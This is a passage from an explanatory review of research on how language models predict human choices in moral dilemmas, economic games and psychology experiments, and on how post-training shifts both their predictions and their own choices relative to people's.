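### Reporting a friend

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) applies the three questions to whistleblowing. The six models tested were Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 30B, all released between late 2024 and the summer of 2025. Each prompt described someone who witnesses a crime and required a yes-or-no answer with a reason.

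The crimes were assault, fraud and burglary, at four levels of severity. The mildest assault was a shove in a hallway, and the worst put the victim in hospital. The frauds ranged from $20 of padded travel expenses to $20,000. The criminal was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member of the witness. Each of the 16 combinations of severity and closeness had 27 versions, and each version had three questions, for a total of 1,296 prompts.

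The models nearly always answered that reporting was right, and every model's median approval rate across the 16 combinations was above 90%. But when asked whether people report such crimes, they answered yes only about half the time on average, and less often when the witness was close to the criminal. When asked whether they would report the crime themselves, they answered yes more than 90% of the time on average. Their own choices therefore matched their moral verdicts much more closely than they matched their predictions of what people do.

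In one example, a witness sees a best friend burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right, because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. It also answered that people don't report the friend, because they feel torn and don't want to betray them. The models' reasons generally used words about loyalty more often when the question was about what people do.

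These answers fit the first row of the table, provided the predictions are accurate. The paper can't show that they are, because nobody observed whether people actually reported crimes. It compares the models' predictions of behaviour with four annotators' answers on 80 of the scenarios, but the annotators judged whether somebody *should* report the crime, which measures professed morality rather than conduct. They agreed unanimously in only 61% of cases.

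The models' predictions correlated with the annotators' answers at 0.88 on average, which is a problem for the paper's main result. If the annotators' views on what one should report varied with the models' predictions, they presumably thought it matters morally how serious the crime is and who committed it. The models' near-constant approval of reporting may then be stricter than what these people profess, though four annotators are too few to settle this.

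A yes-or-no question about people is also a poor way to get a forecast. Suppose a model estimates that 55% of witnesses would report a stranger and 45% would report a brother. It should always answer yes about the stranger and no about the brother, so a 10-point difference in its estimates becomes a 100-point difference in the results. An average of about half therefore doesn't mean that the models predict half of witnesses would report a crime.

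The question about the model's own choice has a different problem. The prompts described the criminal as the witness's friend or relative ("their best friend"), then asked what "you" do. A model could read "you" as an outsider who learns of the crime, and people would probably also find it easier to report somebody else's brother than their own. This could partly explain why closeness mattered less for the models' own choices than for their predictions.

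Not every model followed the pattern. The paper also tested four versions of OLMo, a family of open models. One version answered that reporting was right 84% of the time, that people would report 11% of the time, and that it would itself report 53% of the time, about midway between the other two figures. Another predicted that people would report more often (75%) than it called reporting right (58%).

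### Predicting gifts

Dictator games are a better test of predictions because researchers have recorded what people gave. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions for 108 dictator experiments, some of them unpublished, from 12 countries. They showed each set of instructions to GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and asked each chatbot to imagine 1,000 people in the relevant country facing the decision and estimate how many would make each choice, with a margin of error.

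This prompt avoids the problem with yes-or-no questions because a model's answer can show that people differ. In one experiment, dictators took as many bills as they wanted from an envelope containing ten $1 bills and left the rest for someone else. GPT-4 estimated that 200 of the 1,000 people would keep everything, 300 would leave less than half, 350 would split the money equally, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave it all. The researchers spread each group evenly over the amounts it covers, which gives an average gift of 37.5% of the money.

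Bard and Bing Chat often misunderstood the task. GPT-4 understood it but overestimated people's generosity. In the 94 standard dictator games, people gave 30.6% on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. Its prediction was higher than the actual average gift in 74 of those games.

The table shows the predicted and actual choices in the 41 experiments for which the researchers had the full distribution. The last row is what remains after the other three.

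| Amount given | People who gave it | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Any other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that gifts would cluster at nothing, half and everything, but it badly misjudged how many people would choose each. It overestimated how many would give everything, which raised its average predicted gift by 13.1 points, and underestimated how many would split equally, which lowered the average by 5.1 points.

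If GPT-4 had simply expected people to do what they approve of, it would have predicted too many equal splits. In Niszczota and Antoniou's ratings, people considered an equal split far more appropriate than giving everything away. GPT-4 therefore overestimated people's selflessness more than their fairness. Alternatively, it may sometimes have confused the amount kept with the amount given. It underpredicted the share of people who give nothing by 12.4 points and overpredicted the share who give everything by 13.1 points, and such a mistake would produce errors of roughly equal size.

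GPT-4 was better at predicting how changes to the game would affect people. In eight of the experiments, dictators could also take money from the other player. GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give anything and that equal splits would become rarer. But it predicted an average gift of 17.6%, whereas people took 16.7% on average.

Six other experiments offered only two options, all or nothing, and differed only in the verb used to describe those options. The share of people who made the altruistic choice ranged from 5% when the verb was "boost" to 29% when it was "steal". GPT-4 predicted 36.8% for "boost" and 55% for "steal". It correctly predicted that more people would be altruistic when the verb was "steal", but again greatly overestimated how many would be.

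Memorising published results doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4 much. If it had, we'd expect GPT-4 to predict well-known experiments better, but an experiment's citation count made no significant difference. GPT-4's optimism also remained when Capraro and colleagues looked only at papers online before 2021, around when its training data ended.

We can use these figures to split GPT-4's excess generosity into two parts. As dictator in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 gave away 49% on average. If we treat that as its own choice, it gave 6.6 points more than it predicted people would give, and its prediction was 11.8 points too high. The prompts were very different, so this is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that GPT-4 was generous partly because it overestimated how much people give.

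*A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), the published version of the research, uses 106 sets of instructions and adds GPT-4o. Like GPT-4, GPT-4o predicted the three main types of choice but underestimated selfishness and overestimated altruism. Both models are now old, and newer ones don't seem to have published results on this benchmark. The closest substitute is Huang and colleagues' 2026 test, in which most models were much more accurate when describing how a population would play economic games than when playing the games themselves.

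### Cooperation and gambles

Capraro and colleagues chose the dictator game partly because the other player does nothing. In games where both players act, a player's choice can depend on what they expect the other to do. Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld (2025), in *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, had GPT-4 Turbo play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. It cooperated more than people did and overestimated how much people would cooperate.

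These two errors may be connected. In the prisoner's dilemma with the dollar amounts used earlier, suppose the second player always defects if the first defects, and cooperates with probability *q* if the first cooperates. The first player earns $2 by defecting and expects to earn 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, by cooperating, so cooperating earns more on average when *q* is above one half. A selfish player who wrongly believes that 70% of people return cooperation would therefore cooperate, and would look kinder than people with more accurate beliefs. Bauer and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's decisions fitted a model of preferences for fairness and efficiency, so they probably weren't purely selfish, but its optimism makes it hard to tell how much of the cooperation was kindness.

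Models can also be wrong about people when nobody else's money is involved. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used nearly 10,000 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of a larger prize. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models to predict what people had chosen. They compared the predictions with people's choices and with a simple rule of picking the gamble that pays more on average.

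When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with this rule at 0.94, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61, so they were partly accurate, but they made people seem much more consistent than they are. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

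In this experiment, the models' own choices were similar to their predictions of what people would choose. When GPT-4o chose between the gambles itself, its choices correlated with the rule at 0.90. In the whistleblower results, by contrast, the models' answers for themselves differed from their answers for people. One possible explanation is that whistleblowing gave o3-mini and the other models a familiar conflict between duty and loyalty to draw on, whereas a choice between two gambles looks like a maths problem whoever is making it.

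Assuming that people are rational is different from assuming that they are selfish. GPT-4 predicted too few gifts of nothing, whereas it would have predicted too many if it had assumed that dictators keep as much money as they can. The models overestimated both how well people judge gambles and how generous they are with money. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may be part of the reason, since editors have removed many of the writers' mistakes from the books and articles that models are trained on. Editing might explain why models overestimate people's reasoning, but it is less clear why it would make them overestimate generosity.

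### How well people predict each other

A model may make some of the same mistakes about people that people make themselves. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported in 2000 that people overestimate how generously they themselves will behave, but predict others' behaviour considerably more accurately. They attributed this partly to the fact that people consider what they know about typical behaviour when predicting what others will do, but tend to ignore it when predicting their own actions.

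GPT-4 misjudged 1,000 strangers in much the way people misjudge themselves. A model trained mostly on what people write about their own good intentions could easily make this mistake.

Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported in 1998 that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. Their participants, for example, overestimated how much a payment would increase other people's willingness to give blood. If GPT-4 had learned this bias, it should have predicted that dictators would keep more money than they did. Its optimistic predictions are therefore hard to explain as a copy of what people generally believe about each other.

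But people can also be too optimistic about others. Most of those who predicted the result of FeldmanHall and colleagues' electric-shock experiment expected people to behave better than they did. So whether a model's optimism is unusual may depend on the situation.

Models resemble people more closely for gambles. Liu and colleagues also asked models to look at which sweets somebody chose and judge how strongly each choice suggests that the person likes a particular sweet. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. Both GPT-4o and people inferred roughly what would follow if the chooser were rational. People therefore seem to assume that others are more rational than they are, and a model that does the same may seem realistic to them but predict their choices badly.

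However, Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the same gambles as the models. They cite earlier work by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be less affected by risk than they themselves are. If so, human forecasters would also overestimate people's rationality, but we don't know whether they would do so as much as GPT-4o. Capraro and colleagues' results have the same gap. Researchers could fill it by showing human forecasters the 106 sets of instructions and asking them about the same 1,000 people.

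Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) compare human and model forecasters more directly in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They wrote 450 short scenarios, based on situations from Reddit, in which somebody breaks a social norm, and asked 871 people how observers would react and how they should. Six models answered the same questions, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. The possible reactions included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person and telling the authorities.

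People predicted inaction for 60% of reactions by strangers, compared with 22% of reactions by close friends and family. The models predicted more punishment, especially gossip and verbal confrontation, although the three commercial models also predicted inaction more often when the observer was a stranger. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

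Even fairly recent models can therefore differ from people about both conduct and ideals, and this time the models were harsher rather than kinder. But Rai and colleagues show only that the models disagree with human forecasters. Nobody watched real observers, so the models may have been right about how often people gossip.

Their results also point to an omission in the whistleblower prompts. People expected close friends and family to confront the person directly in 35% of reactions, compared with 8% for strangers. A witness who doesn't report a friend may still confront him, but a model that can only answer yes or no about reporting can't predict that.

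### Do models lack the knowledge or not use it?

GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed from people in dictator games partly because they predicted human behavior inaccurately. They predicted that many people would keep everything, but underestimated how many. A prompt that only asks such a model to behave as it expects people to behave therefore couldn't fully correct the difference.

In familiar games, at least, newer models seem to predict people's choices much better than they match them. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's choices were 24.9 points from people's choices, while its description of how a population would play was only 6.5 points from them. They didn't directly compare each model's choices with its own predictions, but the minimum gap can be calculated from their figures. Their measure is a true distance, so going directly from one distribution to another is never longer than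 going through a third. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices were therefore at least 18.4 points (24.9 − 6.5) from its own description. The same calculation gives at least 17.8 points for Claude Opus 5 and 15.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

So mistaken beliefs about people can explain only a small part of how these models play, though the models may have learned their descriptions of people from published results. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also reports that none of 12 models matched human giving in the dictator game, but it measured the models' choices, not their predictions of what people would do.

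Changing a model's training is another way to separate its choices from its predictions. *Social Priors* (2026) compares prosocially and antisocially trained versions of a Qwen model and an OLMo model. In trust games, the prosocial Qwen model predicted that other players would return more money than the antisocial version did, and it also sent more to strangers. It could therefore have been more generous because it predicted a larger return.

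The OLMo results are harder to explain that way. The prosocial version sent an unfamiliar person $3.4 on average and the antisocial version sent $1.1, even though the antisocial version expected slightly more money back ($13.2, compared with $12.6). This is fairly direct evidence that training can change a model's choices while its predictions stay about the same.

A model sometimes fails to use correct predictions that would help it, as GPT-4 did in Akata and colleagues' coordination game. In the dictator game, predicting what other dictators do doesn't help, because their choices don't affect what the model or its recipient gets. A model that gives half while predicting that a third of people give nothing isn't making a mistake, any more than a person who returns a lost wallet while expecting that others would keep it.

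"Do you report it?" doesn't ask a model to behave as people do, so a model that answers according to what it considers right has interpreted the question reasonably. It is therefore a little misleading to say that models decline to act on what they know. The gap is a problem mainly for researchers who want the model to stand in for people. Telling it to act as a person may not be enough to close the gap, since most of Gao and Raffo's models still cooperated too much when given that instruction, even though the prompt didn't name the game.

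## Whether the difference comes from the text or from later training

A chatbot that gives away half of its money may have learned to do so from its training text, if that text records mostly ideals, or from the raters who later judged its replies. Researchers can test this by comparing the chatbot with the base model it was made from, which was trained without raters. The base model should lean towards people's ideals about as much as the chatbot does if the generosity comes from the text, and should be closer to what people do if it comes from the raters.

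Companies rarely release the base versions of their flagship chatbots, so researchers make this comparison with open models, whose weights anyone can download. They mostly test how well the models predict what people will do, rather than what the models themselves choose, because a base model doesn't reliably answer questions. It can still continue the record of a game that somebody played, and researchers use the probability it gives to the player's next move as its prediction.

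### Games with several rounds

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tested 120 pairs of open models, each pairing a base model with a post-trained one from the same developer. The models came from 23 families and ranged from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. They had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of multi-round games. The last two columns show how often each type of model predicted people's decisions better than its partner.

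| Game | What the person decided | Decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a division of money that may lose value with each delay | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who profits from every sale and may be lying | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or deal with somebody else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
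| Repeated matrix games | Which of two options to choose in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| All games | | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The models didn't write anything. Each one read the rules and the record of play up to a decision, followed by an unfinished line that only the decision could complete. The researchers then looked up the probability of each possible next word and calculated

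predicted acceptance = p(accept) / (p(accept) + p(reject))

If a model gave "accept" a probability of 54%, "reject" 36% and all other words 10%, its predicted chance of acceptance was 60% (54 out of 90). The researchers correlated these predictions with what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. They judged the model with the higher correlation to be the better predictor.

The study left out a pair if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the possible decisions, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. This removed about half of the 480 possible comparisons. Without these rules, base models would still have won, but 79% of the time instead of 91%. The comparisons also aren't independent, since 32 of the 120 pairs belong to the Qwen family.

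The base models that won predicted people's individual decisions only moderately well, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. Some of the losing models did very badly. In the bargaining game, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.39 and the post-trained version −0.27, so the post-trained model tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people in fact refused. Overestimating people's good nature doesn't easily explain this, because a model that did so would predict too many acceptances but could still give worse offers a lower probability of being accepted.

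The base models' advantage might come from the prompt format, because they received plain text while the post-trained models received the same material in the chat format used in their training. Base models still won five times as often as their post-trained partners when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on. These ratios are lower than the original 9.7 to 1, so the format may explain part of the advantage, but a large part remains.

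The researchers also tried different instructions in the bargaining and negotiation games. Across ten wordings that worked, base models beat post-trained models in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Base models still won 100 to 6 when the instructions said that the player wanted to maximise personal gain, and 105 to 3 when the task was to predict what a participant had decided. The second result makes it less likely that post-trained models lost because they were giving their own choices instead of predicting somebody else's.

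The people in these games played against language models. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, the website gave the opponent a human name, such as Alice, and didn't identify it as a model. In the repeated matrix games, from Akata and colleagues' experiment, people knew they might face a machine, and the opponent's moves came from GPT-4. GPT-4 was unusually unforgiving in the prisoner's dilemma, so these players may have had more reason than usual to retaliate. We therefore can't be sure base models would have the same advantage in predicting how people treat each other.

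### One-shot games and gambles

Post-trained models did better when people made a single decision. Shapira and colleagues used about 93,000 human decisions from 2,416 one-shot, two-player games, and post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons. Post-trained models also won 62 of 90 comparisons on 1,001 choices between gambles, which involve no other player.

The same thing seemed to happen at the start of the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4. They were also slightly ahead in the first rounds of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), though these leads are small enough to be due to chance.

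Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that post-training teaches models how people should behave, which is a good guide to what people do in simple decisions but a poor one once players have a history. People who have been cheated may retaliate, and people who want a better price may bluff. Raters wouldn't approve of much of this, so post-training makes models less likely to predict it. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.62. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models.

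However, "how people should behave" can mean what is rational or what is moral, and the two can conflict. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is to defect, which few people would call decent. A choice between gambles may have a textbook answer but usually has no moral one. If post-training moves predictions towards the Nash equilibrium, they get closer to game theory's idea of a rational player, not to professed morality. The results for one-shot games therefore give little support to the claim that raters teach models people's moral ideals.

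In an appendix, every model's correlation with people in the one-shot games lies between about −0.13 and 0.16. If these figures are right, neither type of model could predict the games, and the post-trained models' 57 wins mean very little. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the fairly strong correlations with the Nash equilibrium, so the appendix may contain a mistake. The results for gambles don't have this problem. For example, the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B correlated with people at 0.67, compared with 0.19 for the base version. But some of the largest Qwen models did slightly better before post-training.

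### How mild approval can remove the selfish choices

A common method of post-training rewards a model for replies that raters like and penalises it for moving too far from the base model. In theory, the best solution is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the probability that the base model gives to a reply x, π(x) is the probability after training, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

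Suppose a base model keeps all the money 36% of the time, like the dictators in Engel's data, and shares it the other 64%. Raters slightly prefer sharing, so sharing gets one extra point of reward. The trained model then keeps everything 17% of the time if the penalty weight β is 1, 7% if β is 0.5, and 1% if β is 0.25. A modest preference among raters and a weak penalty for moving away from the base model are enough to make selfish choices very rare, even if nobody tells the model that selfishness is forbidden.

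This would explain how a model can contain the information that many people are selfish and still almost never give selfish answers. Post-training changes how often the model gives each answer, but it can leave the information from the text intact. Shapira and colleagues likewise argue that post-training didn't simply damage the models, because damage should have made them worse at every task, including the one-shot games and gambles.

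The formula explains a model's own choices better than it explains its predictions, though. A rater who prefers generous replies has no obvious reason to prefer overoptimistic forecasts of other people's generosity. If post-trained models also predict too much kindness, they must either fail to separate choosing from predicting or have learned from raters who like hopeful answers about human nature. If raters preferred accurate answers, the same formula implies that post-training would make forecasts more accurate.

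### A perfect correlation with every prediction too high

The good results of post-trained models in one-shot games can be consistent with GPT-4's overestimates of giving in the dictator game, which also involves a single decision. Those results are measured by correlation, which doesn't change when every prediction is off by the same amount.

Suppose that people cooperate 10% of the time in one game, 30% in another and 50% in a third, and that model D predicts 30%, 50% and 70%. Every prediction is 20 points too high, but the predictions correlate perfectly with the actual rates. Model E's predictions of 20%, 20% and 50% are closer to the actual rates, but they don't show that people cooperate more in the second game than in the first.

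| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Correlation with people | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 30% | 50% | | |
| Model D | 30% | 50% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Model E | 20% | 20% | 50% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The last column gives the negative log-likelihood, −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to what a person actually did. Base models are trained with this same penalty, and lower is better. Model D has the best correlation, but model E has the lowest penalty.

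A post-trained model could therefore be like model D, good at recognising which games make people more cooperative but overestimating cooperation in all of them. When base models have the higher correlation in games with several rounds, they have learned something about what makes people cooperate or refuse, but they too could overestimate cooperation overall. So Shapira and colleagues' results don't rule out that the text itself makes models too optimistic about people.

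### A larger test

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used the negative log-likelihood, which does count a constant error. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each record includes the instructions and everything one participant saw and answered. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word.

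A model reads the record and receives a penalty for each human response. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that response a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, had an average penalty of 1.557, equivalent to giving every response a probability of about 21%. This is better than it sounds, since many questions have more than two possible answers and some ask for whole words.

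Binz and colleagues compared the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families before and after post-training. Because some experiments are much harder to predict than others, they expressed each difference as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average penalty after post-training − average penalty before) / standard deviation of the penalties

If the penalties have a standard deviation of 1 and post-training raises their average from 1.50 to 1.61, *d* is 0.11. Measured this way, the average loss was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason, and 0.07 for models trained to process images as well as text.

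Base models won almost every direct comparison, but by small margins. Psychologists usually describe even a *d* of 0.2 as small. If the penalties followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen penalty from the post-trained model was higher than one from the base model about 54% of the time.

The penalty also rises steeply when a model is overconfident. Suppose that 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, and one that gives both options 50% has a penalty of 0.69. A model that gives A 99% has a penalty of 1.39, even though it correctly favors the more popular option. Since post-trained models often give nearly the same answer every time, their losses in Psych-201 might reflect only this lack of variety.

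Binz and colleagues checked whether overconfidence alone explained the loss by counting how often each model's most probable answer was the one the person gave. Overconfidence alone wouldn't lower this count, because it doesn't change which answer is most probable. The count was lower for the post-trained models, so overconfidence can't explain the whole loss. The check doesn't show how much of the loss came from overconfidence and how much from ranking the wrong answer first more often.

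The gap has grown in newer models. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the average loss rose from 0.02 in Qwen2, released in 2024, to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same period, the base models became better at predicting people. This suggests that earlier models had not extracted all the information about human behaviour in the text, and that newer post-training methods move models further from it. But the trend comes from a single developer, and nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can check whether their newest flagship models follow it.

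### Economic games and moral judgments

Post-training weakened predictions least for economic games. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports average losses of 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. The headline results of 0.11 and 0.14 therefore overstate how much post-training affects predictions of sharing and cooperation.

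The low figure may also be an average of gains and losses. The economic games in Psych-201 include repeated games from Akata and colleagues and one-shot games from Zhu and colleagues. Shapira and colleagues used both sets and found that base models did better in the repeated games and worse in the one-shot ones. If the same happened here, the two effects would partly cancel out. Because they share this data, the two papers don't provide fully independent evidence about games.

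Psych-201 also includes measures of professed morality, such as dilemmas about self-driving cars and the problems about action and inaction that Cheung and colleagues used. Binz and colleagues report that post-training made models worse at predicting people across all the domains they examined. If raters brought models closer to people's professed morals, we'd expect post-training to improve predictions in these experiments. A general decline in predicting people could hide a move towards their ideals, but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that post-training simply replaces conduct with professed morality.

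### What personas add

Binz and colleagues also tested whether telling a model about the participant improves its predictions. They put a short interview before each record, covering the participant's age, gender, nationality and education. They added clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results when available.

The interviews had almost no effect. The changes, measured as *d*, ranged from a loss of 0.02 for a small post-trained Llama model to a gain of 0.02 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The result was similar for experiments on how behaviour changes with age, where knowing a participant's age should have helped.

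One possible reason is that the records already contain the participant's earlier responses. If a record shows that somebody refused four low offers in a row, adding that she is 35 does little to improve a prediction of her next decision. Personas might help more when a researcher has no earlier choices to give the model.

### Training models to predict people

Post-training can also make models more like people. Centaur's developers post-trained it on human responses from Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues tested it on tasks outside its training data and found an improvement of *d* = 0.28, twice the average loss from training models to reason. The standard error was 0.10, so the true improvement could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.5.

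A model can reduce its penalty without knowing anything about individuals. If 70% of people choose A, a model that learns to give A a probability of 70% instead of 99% cuts its penalty by more than half, even though it makes the same prediction for everybody. Much of what Centaur learned could be of this kind. That would be consistent with Huang and colleagues' test, in which Centaur matched groups of people well but was among the worst models at predicting individuals.

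The result matters to the argument about text and raters because it shows that the effect of post-training depends on what developers reward. Rewarding a model for predicting people makes it better at predicting them. Developers have no reason to expect the same improvement from rewarding correct proofs and polite replies, and the model may lose some of what it learned in base training.

### Training models to be selfish or moral

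Developers can also choose a set of preferences and train a model to follow them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. Without further training, GPT-4o repaid cooperation with cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the 112 people in an earlier experiment.

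The researchers trained two new versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples. A simple formula generated the correct answers:

value = (1 − κ) × E + κ × K

Here E is the payoff the player expects, given how real people behave, and K is the payoff she would get if the other player used the same strategy. κ was 0 for the selfish version, so only E mattered, and 0.5 for the moral version. K is based on Immanuel Kant's idea that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow.

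Suppose two cooperators get 81 points each, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. A selfish player who moves second takes the 90. A moral player also considers what would happen if everyone did the same. If everyone cooperates when moving first and repays cooperation when moving second, she gets 81 in either role. If everyone cooperates when moving first but betrays cooperators when moving second, she averages 62, because she is equally likely to move first and get 34 or move second and get 90. The 19-point difference easily outweighs what she expects to gain by betraying someone, so she repays cooperation.

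After training, the selfish version never repaid cooperation and the moral version did so 89% of the time. Neither was close to the human figure of 31%, but Lu and colleagues weren't trying to imitate people. The two sets of training examples differed in their games as well as in the preferences they expressed. Lu and colleagues chose most of the games separately for each version, so that its best strategy would differ from that of players with other motives. The selfish version's examples included many games in which a player gains by cooperating first. This may be why it always cooperated when it moved first, even though that was a bad choice given its stated beliefs. Still, the experiment shows that a small amount of later training can stop a model from repaying cooperation or keep it highly cooperative.

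The selfish version learned to betray a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, but this training carried over only partly to other games. In the trust game, it still returned money 55% of the time, compared with 33% for people, although a consistently selfish player would return nothing. In the ultimatum game, it rejected many unequal offers even though accepting them would have earned it more. Prompting was even less effective. When Lu and colleagues told the original GPT-4o to be self-interested, it still cooperated at a high rate.

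OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, reasoning models designed mainly for science, mathematics and programming, behaved selfishly without this extra training. Their cooperation fell to nearly zero in almost all the decisions. This is hard to explain if raters always make models kinder. It makes more sense if training on problems with a single correct answer encourages a model to look for the best payoff.

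Other comparisons suggest that later training doesn't always push models in the same direction. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across four generations of OpenAI models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's models. Affonso attributes these changes to how companies train their models. That is plausible, but a new generation usually has a new base model too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the pretraining text.

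*Whose Norms?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions in situations where a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. Instruction tuning made Llama much more likely to allow the personal preference and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. Developers can therefore move their models in opposite directions even when they all want a helpful assistant.

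### What a base model would give away

The most direct test of whether the text makes models generous would be to measure how much money a base model gives away in a dictator game. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Binz and colleagues report this, and the evidence on predictions is only a partial substitute. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama models comes closer, since the base model lacked the chatbot's biases towards inaction and "no", but those biases are different from generosity.

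*Coopshift* (2026) uses a design that could fill part of the gap. It follows seven families of open models through three stages: the base model, the model after training on example replies, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. It measures the models' own cooperation in six games, including a trust game, and calculates the change within each family before averaging, so that differences between companies aren't mistaken for effects of post-training. But each game offers only two options, so this measure can't show whether a base model would give $2, $5 or nothing.

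A base model also doesn't clearly have a choice of its own. After a table of experimental results, the next number it produces is a prediction about a participant, while in an advice column it is more likely to be a recommendation. A finding that a base model "gives 30%" therefore reflects the prompt as well as the model's training.

Researchers could turn that difficulty into a test by describing the same $10 dictator game in the style of a laboratory report, a newspaper story, a personal diary and an advice column, and measuring the probability the base model assigns to each possible gift. The dictator instructions that Capraro and colleagues collected would provide many versions of the laboratory report, with human results for comparison. The researchers would then give the same texts to the post-trained model.

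If a base model shares generously in every style, the training text alone is enough to produce the lean toward generosity. If it often keeps everything in the laboratory report but gives half in the advice column, it has learned both what people do and what they recommend. Post-training would then matter mainly because it determines which kind of text a chatbot's answer resembles when a user simply asks how much it would give.

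## Whether models act on the values they state

Anna wrote on a questionnaire that an even split was right, then kept eight of her ten dollars. A language model could likewise rate fairness highly when a researcher asks about its values but give a stranger only two of ten dollars. A gap like Anna's would be evidence that the model had learned both what people profess and how their conduct departs from it.

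If models repeat what people profess, their choices should agree closely with their stated values, because both follow the same ideals. If models reproduce what people do, they should depart from their stated values in the same situations as people. If they match neither, the gap between their stated values and their choices should depend mostly on the model and on how a researcher asks. Several recent experiments have found a gap, but most of them compare one kind of answer with another.

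### Ten values and 3,000 requests for advice

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared stated and chosen values in models and people. This paper is separate from *BehaviorBench*, whose first author is also named Huang. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, security, power and tradition. To measure stated values, they gave both groups a standard questionnaire of 40 short statements about values and asked how well each statement described them.

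To measure chosen values, the researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote a response to each request for each value, and each question offered four of these responses. In one example, a mother is upset that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house without discussing it with her. She could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the day, or remind his father of the family's traditions. Someone who often picks answers like the last one presumably scores high on tradition.

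The ten models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 55 Americans who took part, 47 passed enough attention checks to be included. The correlation between stated values and the values reflected in choices was about 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people, so questionnaire answers predicted both groups' choices poorly.

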